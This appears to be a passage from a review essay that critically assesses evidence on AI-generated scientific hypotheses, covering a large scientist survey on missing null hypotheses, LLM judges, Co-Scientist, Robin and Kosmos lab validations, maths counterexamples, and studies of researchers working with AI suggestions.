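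Scores before and after testing were only weakly related in most cases. The AI ideas that reviewers had found most exciting even tended to score lower for excitement afterwards. Screening untested ideas by expert ratings would therefore pass bad ideas almost as readily as good ones, at least in prompting research, a narrow subject with quick, cheap experiments. Much stronger models have since replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They may write better ideas, but that would not make those ideas any easier for experts to recognise.

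### Hypotheses drawn from scientists' own puzzles

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covered a far wider range of subjects, but without blinding. The study started from 121,640 preprints (papers that researchers post online before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. From each paper, a model extracted the puzzle its authors set out to solve, some factual background and the authors' own hypotheses. Then 26 models received the puzzle and background, and each proposed as many hypotheses as the authors had. Each paper's authors rated five of the AI hypotheses from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and from 1 to 7 for how likely they were to pursue each one.

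Of 112,101 scientists invited, 6,749 took part. The researchers excluded incomplete and careless answers, which left 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 people. Respondents resembled non-respondents in career length, publications, citations and previous work with AI. They may still have differed in their opinion of AI, which is harder to check.

The comparison with the authors' hypotheses would mean little if a model had read their paper during training or if the puzzle revealed the answer. To reduce the first risk, Bao and colleagues left out preprints from arXiv, which common training collections include in full. They also searched a sample of one such collection, about 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words), for passages from their preprints. They found four apparent matches, all consisting of common phrases.

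For the second risk, they measured how similar in meaning each sentence of the puzzle and background was to the authors' hypotheses, and discarded the text if any sentence was too similar. To set the limit, they had a model paraphrase 1,000 hypotheses twenty times each and chose a value that flagged 95% of the paraphrases. Two people then read 300 of the remaining texts. One judged that 92% gave no hint of the direction of the authors' answer, and the other judged that 82% did not. Most of the other texts were questions such as how to improve a treatment, which suggest that something improves it but not what. The safeguards are thorough, though nobody outside the companies that make the closed models can check what those models were trained on.

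Because the scientists knew that AI had written the hypotheses, their ratings may partly reflect their feelings about AI. They also did not rate any human hypotheses, so the ratings can show which AI hypotheses they prefer, but not whether AI hypotheses are better or worse than human ones. The findings about what the models proposed do not depend on the ratings.

### The scarcity of null hypotheses

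Only 0.8% of the papers contained a substantive null hypothesis, which predicts no effect, and nearly all the models proposed one for fewer than 0.4% of the papers. In one case, the puzzle was how the political mix of people's social media feeds affects their feelings about the opposing party over six months. The researchers predicted no effect, reasoning that such feelings rest on stable identities. GPT-4o predicted that more opposing content would reduce hostility, and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, predicted that it would reduce hostility in weak partisans and increase it in strong ones.

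In 90.6% of the cases where the researchers had proposed a null hypothesis, none of the models did. Giving the models the paper's introduction made no consistent difference, and an agent that could search the web rarely proposed a null hypothesis. The gap also appeared in a separate sample of journal articles from 2026, where the rate was about 1% for the researchers and at most 0.35% for any model.

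Bao and colleagues suspect that the models learned to propose few null hypotheses from a literature that seldom reports negative results. Another possible cause is later training, which makes models helpful and agreeable. To test this second explanation, they compared three models before and after that training. Two proposed 71% and 91% fewer null hypotheses afterwards, but the third proposed 3% more, so the cause remains unclear.

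The wording of the request may also have contributed. It asked for hypotheses that were "relevant, publishable, novel, and feasible", which could have steered a model that has learned what journals publish away from null hypotheses. The authors also had the advantage of knowing their preliminary results. Models can write null hypotheses on request, since the researchers had o3-mini write 1,000 of them to train the program that detects them. But nobody tested whether a model asked for null hypotheses can choose ones worth testing. The biologist who suspects that a popular drug does nothing for Alzheimer's should ask for null hypotheses explicitly, and not take their absence from a list as evidence that the drug works.

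### Diversity among models

Bao and colleagues compared 19 chat models, which answered directly, with seven reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. To measure diversity, they converted each hypothesis into numbers that represent its meaning and calculated how widely the numbers spread. The chat models' hypotheses were close together, much like the repetitive ideas that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced in 2024. The reasoning models' hypotheses spread significantly more widely, and larger model size alone did not explain the gain. The researchers found no significant difference in diversity between the reasoning models' hypotheses and the human authors'.

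This is good news for anyone who uses a model to search for ideas, and reasoning models are now standard. However, the measure is too rough to distinguish two hypotheses that name different molecules from two that propose different mechanisms. AI ideas can also vary as widely as human ideas without being the same ideas. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) instead examines whether AI ideas as a whole resemble those in published papers.

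### What scientists were willing to pursue

The scientists preferred hypotheses they thought were likely to be true. When a scientist rated one of two otherwise equal hypotheses three points higher for probability, their willingness to pursue it was about 0.9 points higher. Three extra points for novelty or feasibility added only about 0.4 points. The preference for probable ideas was strongest in biology and medicine, where a failed experiment can be very expensive.

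Scientists were also more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, even when the ratings were equal. They rated these hypotheses as more probable and feasible, but less novel. They may have had good evidence for their own hypotheses, which would make similar ones more likely to be true, or they may have favoured their own way of thinking. The ratings can't show which explanation is right, and hiding the source would not help, because scientists recognise their own ideas. Independent experts could rate the same hypotheses blind, but they would know less about the puzzle. In either case, a probability rating is a prediction, and only a test can show whether the hypothesis is true.

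Highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue AI hypotheses, although they rated them no lower for novelty, feasibility or probability. Some of this may be prejudice, or they may already have had enough ideas of their own. The difference between the least and most cited scientists was small, about 0.16 points on the seven-point scale. Previous work with AI made no detectable difference. Hypotheses in the social sciences received the lowest ratings on all three qualities, and Bao and colleagues suggest that models have no settled pattern to follow in a field with many competing theories.

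Even if a model suggests diverse ideas, research could become narrower if scientists choose the probable and familiar ones. To look for signs of this, the researchers analysed nearly 39 million papers in medicine and the social sciences from 2010 to 2025. They counted abstracts with no sentence reporting or predicting the absence of an effect. The share of such abstracts had been falling before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but then rose sharply, and more so in medicine, where researchers use AI more. The topics of papers in both fields also moved away from those of 2010 more quickly than before, and in medicine the range of topics widened briefly and then shrank.

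The timing fits the survey, but the evidence for a causal link is weak. Readers can rarely tell from an abstract whether "no effect" was a prediction or a disappointing result. Work on many of the papers published in 2023 must have begun before ChatGPT existed, so AI could not have suggested their hypotheses. AI may instead have led researchers to use large datasets, in which fewer results fall short of statistical significance. The researchers did rule out the explanation that AI editing removes null statements, because the share of these statements did not change when a model polished 100,000 older abstracts.

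Bao and colleagues also built a simulation in which AI produces more studies but makes their errors more alike and hides more null results. The simulated field learns most at an intermediate level of AI use. This result follows largely from the assumptions that extra studies help less and less while the shared errors keep growing, and Bao and colleagues present it as an illustration rather than as evidence.

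### LLM judges as substitutes for experts

Expert ratings are slow and expensive, so many developers of AI research systems use LLM judges. In 2024, Si and colleagues found that the best of five such judges agreed with their expert reviewers 53% of the time, slightly below the 56% agreement among the reviewers. The judge from a system called the AI Scientist agreed with them 43% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

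Bao and colleagues repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, using three models from 2025 as judges: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and an o4-mini agent that searches the web. The models used the same definitions and scales as the scientists, but their ratings never correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any quality. They placed almost everything in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists gave weak ideas very low scores. Encouraging the models to use the extremes widened the spread only slightly.

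A correlation of 0.35 is less bad than it looks, because each hypothesis in this survey had a single rater and experts often disagree with each other. If two experts' novelty ratings have a correlation of 0.26, as in the reanalysis of the 2024 ideas, then even a judge that perfectly matched the average opinion of all experts would have a correlation of only about 0.5 (the square root of 0.26) with a single expert. The bunching of scores is a more serious problem for a biologist with 1,000 ideas to screen, because a judge that rates nearly all of them as fairly good barely shortens the list.

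The judges also favoured AI hypotheses for novelty. In blind ratings, DeepSeek R1 gave AI hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the authors' own 6.20, while Gemini gave them 6.67 and 4.36. Both judges rated the two groups about equally for feasibility and probability. The higher novelty scores alone do not prove that models favour their own kind of writing, because the human reviewers in 2024 also found AI ideas more novel. But those reviewers' scores differed by only 0.8 points, compared with 2.3 for Gemini, and the later survey has no expert ratings of the authors' hypotheses that could justify the models' scores.

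Newer judges may do somewhat better. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* reports that GPT-5 Mini's novelty ratings had a correlation of 0.385 with experts' ratings, compared with 0.384 for a tool built specifically for the task. The survey also describes a system that compares each idea with the ten most relevant papers it finds. The system judged novelty with 81% accuracy, though on only 32 ideas.

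Bao and colleagues tried to improve on general-purpose judges by training one on the scientists' ratings. They turned the ratings into pairs of hypotheses in which the same scientist had preferred one to the other, and trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, to give each hypothesis a score r. The training assumes that the chance of a scientist preferring hypothesis A to hypothesis B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

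The chance is 50% when the scores are equal and 73% with a one-point lead. Training adjusts the scores to predict the scientists' choices as well as possible. Such a model is called a reward model because developers can use its scores to reward another model during training.

The biology version predicted the preferred hypothesis in unseen pairs 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. Existing reward models were right close to 50% of the time. The three LLM judges did even worse when they rated each hypothesis separately, partly because they often gave both the same score. When they chose between the two directly, they were right 53% to 61% of the time, but their choices changed with the order of the hypotheses and the wording of the question.

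A single reward model for all fields did slightly better than the best LLM judge, scoring 62% to 63% for novelty, compared with 61% for the o4-mini agent choosing directly. Bao and colleagues note that their models also exceed the 61% agreement between independent reviewers at 46 conferences. But those reviewers were judging whole papers, many of them in computer science, so the tasks are not equivalent. The reward model also had the advantage of being able to read each scientist's own hypotheses. Since scientists gave higher probability ratings to ideas like their own, some of the model's accuracy may have come from measuring how closely an idea resembled those hypotheses.

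A laboratory could use such a model to rank a long list of hypotheses as its scientists probably would, which would save them reading time. The ranking would also reproduce their preference for familiar ideas, and the training data contain no record of which hypotheses turned out to be true.

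## AI hypotheses put to the test in laboratories and mathematics

Since 2025, several groups have tested hypotheses from AI systems in the laboratory and reported that some held up. Most of these reports describe a few successes in detail, so what they show about a system depends on how people chose which of its hypotheses to test.

The best-known system is Co-Scientist, which Google built on its Gemini 2.0 model. It consists of several agents, each with its own job. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes what happens after a scientist types in a research goal:

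1. A supervisor agent breaks the goal into tasks and assigns them to the other agents.
2. The generation agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses.
3. The proximity agent groups similar hypotheses, so that the system covers a range of ideas instead of many versions of one.
4. The reflection agent criticises each hypothesis as a peer reviewer would, for correctness, quality and novelty.
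5. The ranking agent runs a tournament in which it compares hypotheses in pairs, with simulated debates.
6. The evolution agent combines and rewrites the leading hypotheses to improve them.
7. The meta-review agent summarises the criticism, which helps the other agents in the next round, and writes the final proposal.

Most of the computing goes into checking hypotheses against papers and databases.

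The tournament uses Elo ratings, a system from chess. A hypothesis gains points when it wins and loses points when it is beaten, and a win over a highly rated opponent earns more than a win over a weak one. If two hypotheses have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected chance that A beats B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 400 points therefore means that A should win about 91% of the time. LLM judges rate almost everything as fairly good, and making them choose between two hypotheses avoids this problem. But Gemini picks the winner here, unlike in chess, where the rules determine who has won. A high rating shows only that Gemini tends to pick that hypothesis, which it also wrote and reviewed.

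The scientist sets the goal, can add comments or ideas in ordinary language along the way, and reads the final proposal. People then choose what to test and carry out the experiments.

### Leukaemia

Google's team asked Co-Scientist for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Experts narrowed a list of 30 candidates to five. Three of the five worked against leukaemia cells in the laboratory, according to AACR's *Eye on AI* (2026), an article from the American Association for Cancer Research. (The article mentions 30 experts, which seems to be a mix-up with the 30 candidates.)

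Co-Scientist and the experts together had a success rate of three out of five. The result doesn't show how many of the other 25 candidates work, so the system's own success rate could be anything from 10%, if none of them do, to 93%, if they all do. Five drugs are a very small sample, and three successes are compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%. There is also no baseline. Many substances kill cancer cells in a dish, and the same experts might have found three effective drugs without Co-Scientist.

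Another result is harder to explain that way. Co-Scientist suggested KIRA6, a compound that blocks a stress-response enzyme, with no additional human input. Nobody had tested KIRA6 against this leukaemia. It killed leukaemia cells at concentrations up to 18 times lower than those that harmed healthy cells, according to Clinical Laboratory International's *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug* (2026). A general poison would not show such a gap, although 18 was the best result rather than the typical one.

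### Liver fibrosis

In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested Co-Scientist on liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver that can lead to cirrhosis. They asked it how epigenomic changes, which alter gene activity without altering the DNA sequence, contribute to the disease. The system suggested blocking three kinds of protein: HDACs, DNMT1 and BRD4. For comparison, Gary Peltz, the Stanford geneticist who led the study, picked two other targets from the literature, EZH2 and SMARCA2/4.

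The team engineered human stem cells so that cells producing collagen, the main material of scars, would glow, then grew them into tiny liver-like structures called organoids. They added a protein that triggers scarring, together with a drug, and measured the glow over the following days. They also counted the cells to see whether the drug was toxic. Vorinostat, an approved cancer drug that blocks HDACs, prevented fibrosis without harming the cells, and so did all three BRD4 inhibitors. The DNMT1 inhibitor was toxic and didn't reduce fibrosis. The drugs against Peltz's two targets had no effect on fibrosis.

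Two of Co-Scientist's three targets worked, and neither of Peltz's two did. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If two of the five targets work and chance alone decides who picks which, Co-Scientist will get both 30% of the time. Peltz is also only one scientist, and he had already helped the system by restricting the question to epigenomic changes.

His failures also raise a question about the test. EZH2 inhibitors had reduced fibrosis in two mouse models, so the mice or the organoids may be a poor guide to what happens in people. The organoids contain no immune cells, which play a large part in many liver diseases. Each drug was added at the same time as the trigger, so the experiment tested whether it prevents scarring, while patients usually need a drug that reverses scarring or stops it getting worse. Peltz told Dolan (2025), in *Google’s AI co-scientist just solved a biological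 mystery*, that his laboratory is now testing vorinostat on established fibrosis.

The search that led to vorinostat is more impressive than the score. Peltz was writing a grant application on the subject, and the suggestion surprised him. He then found more than 180,000 papers on liver fibrosis, of which only seven mentioned vorinostat and two directly investigated it as a treatment. Guan and colleagues cite earlier signs of an effect in cells and rodents, so the idea wasn't wholly new, but very few specialists would have come across it.

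Later summaries made the finding sound stronger than it was. Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) reports that vorinostat blocked 91% of "a damage response that can drive liver scarring". The 91% is the drop in the number of genes around which the scarring trigger had changed how the DNA was packed. A BRD4 inhibitor reduced that number by only 43% and still blocked fibrosis, so the percentage doesn't measure how much scarring a drug prevents.

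### A question with an unpublished answer

Google also tested Co-Scientist on a question that a laboratory had already answered but not published. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues had spent years working out how pieces of DNA called cf-PICIs spread between species of bacteria. A cf-PICI can make a protein shell but not the tail it needs to get into a new cell. Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, have tails, but a phage can usually infect only one species or strain. The researchers found that the shells attach to tails from many different phages, which lets the DNA enter many kinds of bacteria.

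In Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, Penadés explains that when Google approached the researchers, they decided to set its AI co-scientist a question they had already explored. According to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses*, the system received only the question, Costa's introduction to it and his list of references. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) report in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that the system returned five ranked hypotheses, and that the top one matched the unpublished result. Other leading models they tried did not find the answer.

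Critics objected that Co-Scientist had access to part of the answer in a 2023 paper by the same team on how these elements steal phage tails. The researchers then thought that a cf-PICI could take tails only from a phage infecting the same cell. They later discovered that the shells can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Only that last step was missing from the 2023 paper, and it may have been easy for the system because its reasoning did not include the assumed restriction that had held the researchers back.

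Penadés agrees that everything was already in print, but says the pieces were in different places and the system put them together. He adds that the other four hypotheses made sense, and that his laboratory is working on one that the team had never thought of. This is a reasonable defence of the system's usefulness. According to Clinical Laboratory International's summary of his commentary, Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine likewise finds that drug hypotheses from such systems mostly recombine known facts, though a good deal of human research does too.

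Another weakness is that the people who supplied the question and the introduction knew the answer, which can influence which facts they include even when they don't intend to give a hint. Bao and colleagues checked for such hints in their survey of scientists and still found some in the texts that passed the check. The common comparison between the system's few days and the team's many years is also unfair to the team, because those years included the experiments that showed the mechanism was real.

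Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons that Google's study was "more of a showcase paper" and short on technical detail. She said other scientists could not easily repeat such an expensive study without working with Google. That may be changing, since Google DeepMind announced in May 2026 that it would open the system to individual researchers.

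### Robin and a second round of experiments

Robin, a system from the San Francisco organisation FutureHouse, proposes experiments and also analyses their results, which Co-Scientist does not do. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues used it to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness (*Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, 2025). Robin's first agent read the literature and suggested boosting phagocytosis, the process by which certain cells at the back of the eye swallow and break down waste. A second agent assessed drugs that might do this, and the researchers tested ten. A third agent, Finch, analysed the data and picked out Y-27632, which blocks the enzyme ROCK.

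Robin next proposed an experiment to find which genes the drug affected. Finch found higher activity in ABCA1, a gene that researchers had already linked to the disease. Its protein pumps fats out of cells. Robin then used the first round of results to choose more drugs. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. It raised phagocytosis to 1.89 times the level in control cells.

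The second round matters because the best of ten results may be a fluke. If ten useless drugs each have a 5% chance of looking effective by accident, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. A second drug with the same target is much less likely to then perform best by accident too. By May 2026 the group had also confirmed results in cells taken from human retinas.

These experiments support the claim that ROCK inhibitors increase phagocytosis. Because they were done in cultured cells, they can't show whether more phagocytosis would help patients, as Robin originally hypothesized.

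People also did more of the thinking than Rodriques and colleagues suggest when they call the intellectual framework "entirely AI-driven". AACR reports that experts judged which of Robin's hypotheses were feasible enough to test. Finch needs very precise instructions from specialists to analyse data accurately, and Robin can't yet write laboratory protocols precise enough to carry out.

Estimates of the time saved depend on what they count. AACR reports that Robin cut the time needed to reach an experiment from more than 300 hours to less than two. Clinical Laboratory International quotes 872 to 937 human hours for all the thinking in a full cycle. Both figures for human hours are estimates, and the laboratory work still takes as long as before.

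According to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, FutureHouse knew of no earlier proposal to treat the disease with ROCK inhibitors. Some readers called the idea obvious in retrospect, and the team does not present it as a bold leap.

### An audit of Kosmos

Edison Scientific, a company with close ties to FutureHouse, built Kosmos to make discoveries in existing datasets. A run lasts up to 12 hours. During an average run, Kosmos reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code, and each statement in its final reports cites either a paper or an analysis. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) tested the accuracy of 102 statements from three reports. Scientists checked each one by repeating the analysis or searching the literature, without seeing the evidence Kosmos had cited. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

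| Type of statement | Checked | Supported | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 81 | 79.4% |

On average, each report contained seven statements that the scientists could not support. Interpretations, which combine data and literature into a claim about what the results mean, were supported least often. There were only 19, so the true share could be anywhere from about 35% to 80%. This row still matters most for hypothesis generation, because a hypothesis is much more like an interpretation than a measurement.

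One of the runs shows how correct calculations can lead to an unsupported conclusion. Kosmos received measurements of chemicals in the brains of mice, from an unpublished study of why cooling protects the brain from injury. Its numbers were almost identical to the original researchers', and it reached the same main conclusion, that cooled brains recycle more of the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Kosmos also ruled out that the brains were making more of these building blocks from scratch. The data couldn't support that, because they recorded amounts at one moment, not rates of production. Mitchener and colleagues point out the problem themselves. A reader who checked the cited code would have found that it ran correctly, and would have needed some biochemistry to see that it didn't answer the question.

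They also estimate that a run does about four months of expert work, assuming 15 minutes for each paper and two hours for each analysis. Their scientific collaborators put it at about six months. The four-month figure measures the amount of work, not its value, since a scientist with the same question might not need to read 1,500 papers.

### Counterexamples in mathematics

Mathematicians can sometimes check an AI's proposal in minutes. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn one point, such as (x, y, z), into another using polynomials, which are formulas that use only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space around each point. If it is not zero at a point, the map is reversible near that point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, polynomials can reverse the whole map.

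In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used the model Claude Fable 5 to find a map that breaks this rule, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports. The new point has these coordinates:

- first: y²(3xy + 4)(xy + 1) + z(xy + 1)³
- second: 3xy²(3xy + 4) + 3xz(xy + 1)² + y
- third: 2x − x³z − 3x²y

On the day of the announcement, the mathematician John Baez explained how to check the result (Baez 2026). The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Nobody can reverse such a map, because there is no way to tell which of the three points to go back to. A reader can confirm by hand that the three points map to the same place. At the second point, for example, xy is −3/2, so 3xy + 4 and xy + 1 both equal −1/2, and the first coordinate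 of its image is 9/16 − 13/16 = −1/4.

On the same day, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* using Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof. Finding the map was much harder than checking it. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, a post on his blog What's new, that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

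Some counterexamples are harder to check. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, a square grid gives about 2n, and a carefully scaled grid gives slightly more. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number is n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many n, some arrangements have at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a positive constant. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

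The counterexample is an infinite family of arrangements, and the proof that they exist uses advanced algebraic number theory, so nobody can confirm it by substituting a few numbers. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), one person ran the model and two others verified the proof. A group of outside mathematicians also checked it and wrote a companion paper. Checking the proof took expertise, but nobody had to trust the model or wait for an experiment.

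As with the drug candidates, the mathematical tools were already known, although their use on this problem seems to be new, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Several experts OpenAI consulted thought that a proof of the conjecture would have taught mathematicians more than the counterexample did.

Most mathematicians had expected Erdős to be right. In biology, scientists might never have tested such an unexpected idea, because they prefer probable and familiar hypotheses. An unpopular idea has a better chance in mathematics because a proof doesn't depend on those preferences.

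### Unreported failures

A check that no false idea can pass also makes a model's failures less important, because any idea that passes is true however many bad ones the model produced first. OpenAI ran its model on a collection of Erdős problems, but the announcement doesn't give the number the model solved. The proof is just as good without that number, but a mathematician would need it to decide whether to use the model on a different problem.

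In biology, unreported failures weaken the successes too. Suppose 20 laboratories each test a false hypothesis from an AI, and each has a 5% chance of a misleading positive result. On average, one will see a success. If it publishes and the other 19 don't, readers will see one success and no failures. Google DeepMind mentions researchers from more than 100 institutions who helped develop and test Co-Scientist, while its main paper covers three biomedical problems. The other researchers may have had equally good results, poor ones, or none yet. Employees of the developers also co-wrote the studies of all three systems, and they have an interest in good results.

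A fairer test would compare equal numbers of drugs drawn at random from the AI's list, chosen by specialists without AI, and drawn at random from a drug collection. The people running the experiments would not know which group each drug came from. The drugs from the collection would show how often a drug works by luck. A fourth group, picked by experts from the AI's list, would show how much the experts contribute. Their contribution may be large, since Peltz told Dolan that AI output is most valuable to people with expertise in the subject, who are best placed to assess it. Such a test would not be much more difficult to run. Guan and colleagues tested 25 drugs in their organoids, so a single laboratory could run a small version.

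Newer models might do better in a test like this. Co-Scientist ran on Gemini 2.0 for the published experiments, and Robin ran on OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7. The companies have since released much stronger models. A better model would shorten the search for candidates, but each candidate would still have to go through the same trials.

Many promising drugs fail in those trials. Guan and colleagues note that many treatments for liver fibrosis did well in early studies and then proved unsafe or ineffective in patients. The developers of both Co-Scientist and Robin accept that their drug candidates need further preclinical and clinical testing, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Choosing drugs that doctors already prescribe helps, because their side effects are known. But people with cancer may accept side effects from vorinostat that people with slowly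 worsening liver disease would not. A glaucoma drug that works at the front of the eye may also not reach the back of it in useful amounts.

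## Experiments in which researchers work with AI suggestions

Experts picked which of Co-Scientist's 30 leukaemia candidates to test, so the successes depended on their judgement as well as on the system. Other studies have examined human judgement directly by giving researchers AI suggestions or feedback and measuring how they respond.

### Student teams with and without AI

In *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026), 35 student teams wrote one-page research proposals on questions in machine learning and language processing. Eighteen teams worked with AI and 17 without it. Each team submitted a draft and, a week later, a revised version, for a total of 70 proposals. Human reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 for overall quality and on five separate criteria, including novelty and feasibility.

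The AI teams' proposals scored 0.04 points higher overall (95% confidence interval −0.31 to 0.40), which is no sign of an advantage. But the interval is wide. A week of revision raised scores by 0.18 points on average, and a study of this size could have missed a benefit from AI twice that large, or a harm larger than 0.18 points.

A bigger problem is that only one of the 20 questions had both kinds of team working on it. Suppose AI improved the proposals by 0.3 points, but the AI teams happened to get harder questions, which lowered their scores by 0.3 points. The averages would be equal, and nobody could tell why. Reviewers also ranked the proposals on each question, which could have been a more direct test, but a ranking can't show whether AI helped when every proposal in it comes from the same kind of team. Chen and colleagues therefore call their result an association. Giving each question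 to both kinds of team would have fixed this problem without much extra effort.

The finding about revision doesn't have this weakness, because it compares each team with itself on the same question. Both groups improved their proposals when they revised them, the human teams by 0.24 points and the teams that had drafted with AI by 0.13. Chance could easily explain the difference between these gains.

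From the records, Chen and colleagues could match 19 students to the AI condition and 31 to the other, which suggests that most AI "teams" were one student with an AI system and most of the others were pairs. If so, the equal scores are more favourable to AI than they look, because the software took the place of a classmate. It would also make this one of the few experiments to compare AI with human advice, although a fellow student is not a very demanding standard.

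After the study, students in the AI condition rated AI as more helpful than they had expected (3.57 against 3.25 on a five-point scale), but as less of a time-saver (3.21 against 3.53). These averages come from fewer than twenty people, not all of whom answered both times. Still, perceived helpfulness rose with no detectable rise in quality, which is a reason not to judge an assistant by its users' opinions.

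### An AI judge's preference for AI-assisted work

Chen and colleagues also had LLM judges score the proposals. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, came closest to the human reviewers' scores. Across all six ratings, the reviewers gave proposals written with and without AI the same average score, 3.605, while GPT-4.1 gave them 3.90 and 3.76 respectively. GPT-4.1 scored 94% of the AI-assisted proposals and 76% of the others at least 4 out of 5 for overall quality. Its scores differed most from the reviewers' on how widely an idea could apply, where it scored the AI-assisted proposals 0.35 points higher than the others and the reviewers scored them 0.16 points lower.

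Anyone who had used only GPT-4.1 to evaluate the experiment would have concluded that AI improves research proposals, but the evidence that the model and the reviewers really differ is weaker. When each proposal counts once, the difference just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.059). It passes the threshold when the six ratings count separately (p = 0.011), but that adds ratings, not proposals. The problem with the questions also applies here, since GPT-4.1 may have given the AI teams higher scores because of the topics they received.

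Matching the average human score was also a poor guide to whether a judge could pick the best proposal. GPT-4.1 chose the same winner as the human panel on 55% of the questions, while individual reviewers did so on 70%. The human figure is somewhat inflated because each reviewer's own ranking was part of the panel's average. Qwen 2.5, an older open model, was typically about as far from the panel's scores as an individual reviewer was, yet its rankings were almost unrelated to the panel's. A judge can get this result by giving every proposal a score near the human average.

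### Chemists who use AI to reason about molecules

The students could use AI for any part of their proposal, but the system in *HALO* (Jeon, Chang and colleagues, 2025) was built around one way of reasoning that the researchers had observed in medicinal chemists. These chemists often start from a molecule with some useful activity and swap small fragments of it to improve several properties at once. The properties conflict, so a change that improves a drug's absorption may also make it more toxic to the liver.

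HALO first generates dozens of variants and groups them by which of four properties got better and which got worse. An LLM then explains what the molecules in a group have in common and suggests fragments that might repair the property that got worse. Finally, HALO proposes combinations of changes from different groups. The chemist can apply a combination with a click, see the predicted properties change, and edit the molecule by hand.

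Ten medicinal chemists with 8 to 15 years of experience spent 30 minutes on a task with HALO and 30 minutes on a similar task with a simpler system. The simpler system also had a molecule generator and an LLM, so the experiment compared two ways of using AI and didn't test how the chemists would have done without AI. They submitted seven molecules each time. With HALO, an average of 3.16 of the four properties improved, compared with 2.25 with the simpler system, and the statistical result implies that nearly all the chemists did better with HALO. The molecules they submitted with HALO were also more varied, with an average structural similarity of 46% compared with 58%.

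These improvements are predictions from the same program that HALO uses, so a chemist who keeps editing until the predictions look good will score well even if the predictions are wrong. Jeon and colleagues put the cost of a laboratory test at about $2,500 per compound, so testing all 140 submitted molecules would have cost around $350,000. Testing one or two from each session would have cost much less and given some idea of whether the gain was real.

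How the chemists worked is more informative than the scores. They pressed a button whenever they had an insight, meaning a plausible new idea about where to go next. Before the first insight, they had the AI generate molecules about nine times on average and made about three by hand. Afterwards, they used the AI between one and two times and made about four by hand. One chemist said that using the AI to generate more molecules at that point would have felt like starting over. Another couldn't describe the new idea precisely enough for the AI to work on it. Half the chemists found that HALO offered too many suggestions once they knew what they wanted.

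The time limit may explain some of the drop, because a chemist who has an insight after 20 minutes has only 10 left. But it doesn't explain why work by hand went up slightly while use of the AI fell sharply. The chemists seem to have used the AI to search for ideas and done the judging and refining themselves, which is roughly the division of labour that the blind comparisons support.

### Feedback sent to authors of preprints

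AI can also help after a study is finished, by criticising the draft. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment, run in 2024, on 31,020 preprints from 150 fields. For 15,542 of them, the team emailed the authors a private link to LLM-written feedback on their paper, including a review, alternative titles and a grammar check. The other preprints' authors received nothing.

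Over the next month, the authors who got feedback posted 0.044 revised versions per paper, compared with 0.039 in the control group. This is a relative increase of 12.55%, but only about one extra revision for every 200 papers, or roughly 76 in total. Many authors probably never opened the link, so the effect on those who read the feedback must have been larger. Random assignment makes it reasonable to conclude that the emails caused the increase.

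It is less certain what in the emails caused this. Any email about a paper might remind its author to make corrections they had already planned, and no control group received an email without feedback. Wang and colleagues considered including such a group but worried that authors would treat the emails as spam. They report that revisions in the feedback group included somewhat more changes of substance, although this was only a tendency. Among authors who had hardly used LLMs before, those in the feedback group also used them slightly more over the following year, with an estimated 15.0% of the text in their abstracts coming from an LLM, compared with 14.2% in the control group. That suggests that some authors took an interest in the feedback itself. The experiment shows that AI feedback changes what authors do, but not whether they were right to follow it, because nobody assessed whether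 the revised papers were better.

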